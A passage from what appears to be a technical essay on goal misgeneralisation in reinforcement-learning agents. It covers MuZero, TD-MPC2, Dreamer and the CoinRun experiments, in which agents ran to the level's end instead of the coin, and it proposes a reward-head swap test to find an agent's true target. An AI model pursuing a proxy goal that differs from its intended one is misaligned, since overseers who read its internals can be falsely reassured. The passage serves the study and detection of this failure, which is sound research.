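p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

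The first sum covers possible reward functions R and measures how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing each one. The second covers fixed policies d that pursue nothing in particular. If pursuit of a reward explains the path better than a fixed policy does, but the real reward is low, Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

In a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. It gave only 7% for a path on which the agent got stuck after starting from a new place. The method requires a list of possible rewards, and the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

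The whole procedure is the right thing to study for predicting what the current agent will do. The heads are more informative about what the same agent would do with a better model or a deeper search, but they may disagree with each other, as the accurate reward head and the faulty value head do here.

### What this means for each design

The case for reading the reward and value heads as the agent's working objective is strongest in TD-MPC2, where they score every candidate plan. But the value head estimates all the return after a plan's third step, so an inspector who looks only at the reward head sees a small part of what the planner maximises.

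In MuZero, the policy prior also limits which futures the search considers, and the value head can still reflect rewards that no longer exist. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) showed how slowly MuZero can change its behaviour after a reward changes. In a version of *MountainCar* where an episode could end in two places, MuZero first learned that the hilltop was worth 4 and the valley floor 2. The researchers lowered the hilltop to 1 and let MuZero practise only near it, then started the car between the two places. An ideal planner would have gone to the valley straight away.

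MuZero didn't do so reliably. Van Seijen and colleagues measured the delay in training steps, weighted by the share of test episodes in which the agent failed to reach the valley in time. This weighted delay was about 2,240 steps for MuZero's best setting and 7,300 for Sarsa, a method without a world model. Doubling MuZero's search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference. Each destination was 80 to 120 steps away, so MuZero had to rely on its value head for most of the journey. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think part of the problem is that MuZero updates values only for states it visits. In other states, the value head could still reflect the hilltop's old reward.

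Turner's argument applies most directly to Dreamer, even though Dreamer has a world model. The heads helped shape the actor's behaviour during training, but the actor and the heads generalise separately, so they may disagree in an unfamiliar state.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfectly accurate list of predicted rewards doesn't identify a unique target. The simplest reason is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A less obvious one is *potential-based shaping*, the formula that Li and colleagues used in SLOPE:

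r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it is 0 where an episode ends. Over a whole episode, the potential added at the end of one step cancels the potential subtracted at the start of the next. Only the first term remains:

new return = old return − Φ(starting state)

Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

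Suppose Φ is 1 in cell 1 of the corridor and 0 everywhere else, and the robot starts in cell 2. The discount is 0.9.

| Plan | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right three times | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |
| Left once, then right four times | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.66 | 0.9, −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.66 |
| Left forever | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, … | 0 |

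A reward head trained on the shaped rewards outputs 0.9 when the robot steps into cell 1. An inspector who reads this reward without adding the penalties that follow might wrongly conclude that the robot is aiming at the wall as well as the coin. The two reward functions rank all three plans identically.

The example also shows why it is risky to replace a reward head without considering the value head. Shaping lowers the correct value of cell 1 from 0.73 to −0.27. If the robot looks one step ahead from cell 2 with matching heads, the left step scores 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.27) = 0.66 and the right step scores 0.81, so it goes right. With the shaped reward head and the old value head, the left step scores 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 1.56, so the robot walks to the wall.

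Shaped rewards are harmless because they give the same ranking in every environment, including new ones. Langosco and colleagues contrast such equivalent rewards with reward functions that agree only in the situations an agent has met. For example, "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" agree as long as the coin always lies by the wall, so an accurate head can track either object.

### The coin at the end of the level

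Langosco and colleagues produced the best-known example of this ambiguity with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained agents with PPO, without a world model. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

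An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may be because the trained agent avoided monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it kept moving to the right.

Langosco and colleagues also averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's output was highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. They concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right.

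This is good evidence that an actor and a critic trained together can generalise differently, but weaker evidence that the critic had a goal of its own. A critic predicts return, and in training a position beside the wall meant a reward of 10 was about to arrive. PPO also doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so a low value beyond the wall couldn't have stopped the agent.

The attribution results need more caution. Gradient maps of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but a gradient can be small even for a feature that decides the output. In an earlier analysis, members of the team had applied an attribution tool built for a previous study of CoinRun, and it generally gave the coin no positive value once the coin had moved. That result is open to several objections:

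- The network had trained on the original version of the game, but the altered levels came from a later version with slightly different graphics. More than the coin's position had therefore changed.
- The tool shows only the most important directions in the network's activity. The team selected these directions on the altered levels, where a weakened response to the coin might not make the selection.
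- A low attribution can mean that the network failed to detect the coin, or that it detected the coin and gave it little weight.

The comparison of average values doesn't depend on this tool, so it remains the stronger evidence about the critic.

More varied training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and reported that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

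Ordinary training may still give too little weight to rare levels that separate the coin from the wall. If 1% of levels do so, an agent that always runs to the wall can collect about 99% of the possible return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent trained to nearly maximise average return can misgeneralise in this way, while one that minimises its worst expected shortfall can't. In grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. A reward head trained on average loss has the same weakness as an agent trained on average return.

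It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects of various shapes and colours, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

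Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on two objects, one after the other. Features of the first object still attracted an agent after it had learned to pursue the second. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. An agent's target may therefore be a graded set of preferences that depends on its whole training history. These agents learned with PPO too, so the results don't show whether a reward head would have revealed the preferences.

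### A test with three destinations

The following proposed test would address these questions together in one world-model agent. No published study appears to have run it on MuZero, TD-MPC2 or Dreamer.

The corridor becomes a junction with three arms. During training, the coin always lies against a striped wall in one arm, and a red tile that never gives a reward lies in another. The arms change places between episodes so that the robot can't succeed by always turning the same way. After training, the inspector proceeds as follows:

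1. Build new levels with the coin, the striped wall and the red tile in separate arms, all equally far from the robot.
2. Unroll the world model down each arm and record the reward and value predictions. Read the heads on encoded real pictures of the same places too.
3. Let the robot act, and count how often it enters each arm. In 100 levels, a robot that chose at random would enter each arm about 33 times.
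4. Freeze everything else and replace the reward head with one that predicts 1 for reaching the red tile and 0 otherwise. In an agent with a continuation head, change the predicted end of the episode as well.
5. Run the robot again without any training.
6. Retrain the value head on the new rewards and run it once more. Then do the same after retraining the actor or policy prior.

The inspector can train the new reward head on stored recordings relabeled with the new rewards. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses this method to train a reward predictor for a new task, and then trains a policy inside the world model.

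Replacing the head might itself disturb the agent, so the inspector should also fit a new head to the original rewards and check that behaviour in the training levels stays the same. The check has to use those levels because the new head may track the wall even if the old one tracked the coin, since both fit the recordings equally well, and behaviour could then differ in levels that separate the two.

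The table interprets the possible results. "At once" means after step 5, and "later" means only after some of the retraining in step 6.

| Heads predict reward at | Robot goes to | Switches to the tile | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | coin | at once | The heads guide the choice and track the intended object. |
| coin | coin | later | The heads agree with the robot's target, but replacing the reward head alone doesn't change it. |
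| wall | wall | at once | The heads guide the choice and track the wrong object. A better world model would take the robot to the wall more reliably. |
| wall | wall | later | The value head or policy has also learned the wrong object, so correcting the reward head alone won't help. |
| coin | wall | at once | The reward head has some influence, but the policy prior or errors in the search outweighed it before. |
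| coin | wall | later | The policy has departed from the heads, and reading them would give false reassurance. |
| wall | coin | at once | The reward head has some influence, but another part of the agent corrected its mistake before. |
| wall | coin | later | The policy has generalised better than the heads. |
| different places for reward and value | coin or wall | at once or later | The heads conflict. An immediate switch shows that the reward head can decide; a later one points to the value head or policy. |
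| neither coin nor wall | any arm | at once or later | The heads may respond only to the coin and wall together, so they don't explain the original choice. |
| any arm | no arm consistently | at once or later | The robot had no clear target here until the new reward supplied one. |
| any arm | any arm | never | The new head may be unable to detect the tile, or retraining may have failed. The swap reveals nothing about the original target. |

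Some of these results follow from the design. A trained Dreamer actor can't switch at once, so the informative comparison for Dreamer is between the heads and the actor before the replacement.

In TD-MPC2, the result depends on how far away the objects are. Suppose the old value head tracks the coin, which is six steps away in one direction, and the red tile is in the other direction. With a discount of 0.9, a three-step plan towards the coin scores 0.9³ × 0.81 = 0.59. If the tile is three steps away, going there scores at least 0.81, so the robot switches to the tile at once. If the tile is four steps away, a three-step plan ends one step short of it and scores only 0.9³ × 0.43 = 0.31 under the old value head, so the robot goes to the coin. The inspector should therefore repeat step 5 with the objects at several distances before concluding that the reward head has no influence.

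For MuZero, the inspector should also repeat step 5 with equal prior probabilities for all actions, in case the old prior prevents the search from ever exploring the turn towards the tile. If MuZero then goes to the tile, the prior had been blocking the change.

### How close published work has come

The nearest published experiment is by Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*. They modified Dreamer so that its reward prediction depends only on a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. The network estimates these properties from the latent state, and an explicit formula turns them into a reward. In a grid, the predicted chance of reward is

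P(x = goal's x) × P(y = goal's y)

so moving the goal requires changing only two numbers. Tamassia and colleagues trained agents to reach one room out of four, or to push boxes to certain places. They then changed the formula to reward the opposite room or other places, without collecting any new experience.

When a tree search chose the actions, the change took effect at once. The search succeeded in 75.6% of attempts using a model that had learned the properties from labels on every state, compared with 79.3% using a perfect simulator. Most failures involved distant goals, partly because the search had no value head to evaluate states at the edge of its tree. The ordinary actor adapted to all five new tasks, but only after retraining in imagination.

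Tamassia and colleagues also gave the standard Dreamer new reward and continuation heads, trained on relabelled recordings, and then trained a new actor and critic. The agent failed on all five tasks. When they retrained the whole world model as well, it succeeded only in the smallest grid. So if behaviour doesn't change after retraining, the old target may not be the reason. The latent states may lack information that the new task needs, because training on the old rewards helped to shape them. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) also reports that planning with a previously trained world model and reward predictor was generally weak until the agent had fine-tuned on 100,000 frames of the new task.

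Experiments that change the environment's reward, instead of the head, are harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and the second-generation Dreamer on a task like van Seijen and colleagues' *MountainCar* test, using a simulated arm and two targets. Neither agent adapted. Maps of Dreamer's predicted rewards showed that its reward head was wrong. When the agent kept its old recordings, the head continued to overestimate the target whose reward had dropped. When new recordings replaced them, the head learned the correct reward there but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Dreamer's failure to adapt therefore can't show whether it would have followed a correct head.

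*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by deleting old recordings only near the states the agent was revisiting. Both agents then adapted substantially better, which suggests that the outdated predictions were a large part of the problem. Inserting a finished reward head, as in the proposed test, would avoid the learning problem.

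An inspector can't use Tamassia and colleagues' agent to answer the coin-and-wall question, because the agent's designers chose the properties that determine the reward. The test requires an ordinary reward head that has learned from pictures what earns a reward.
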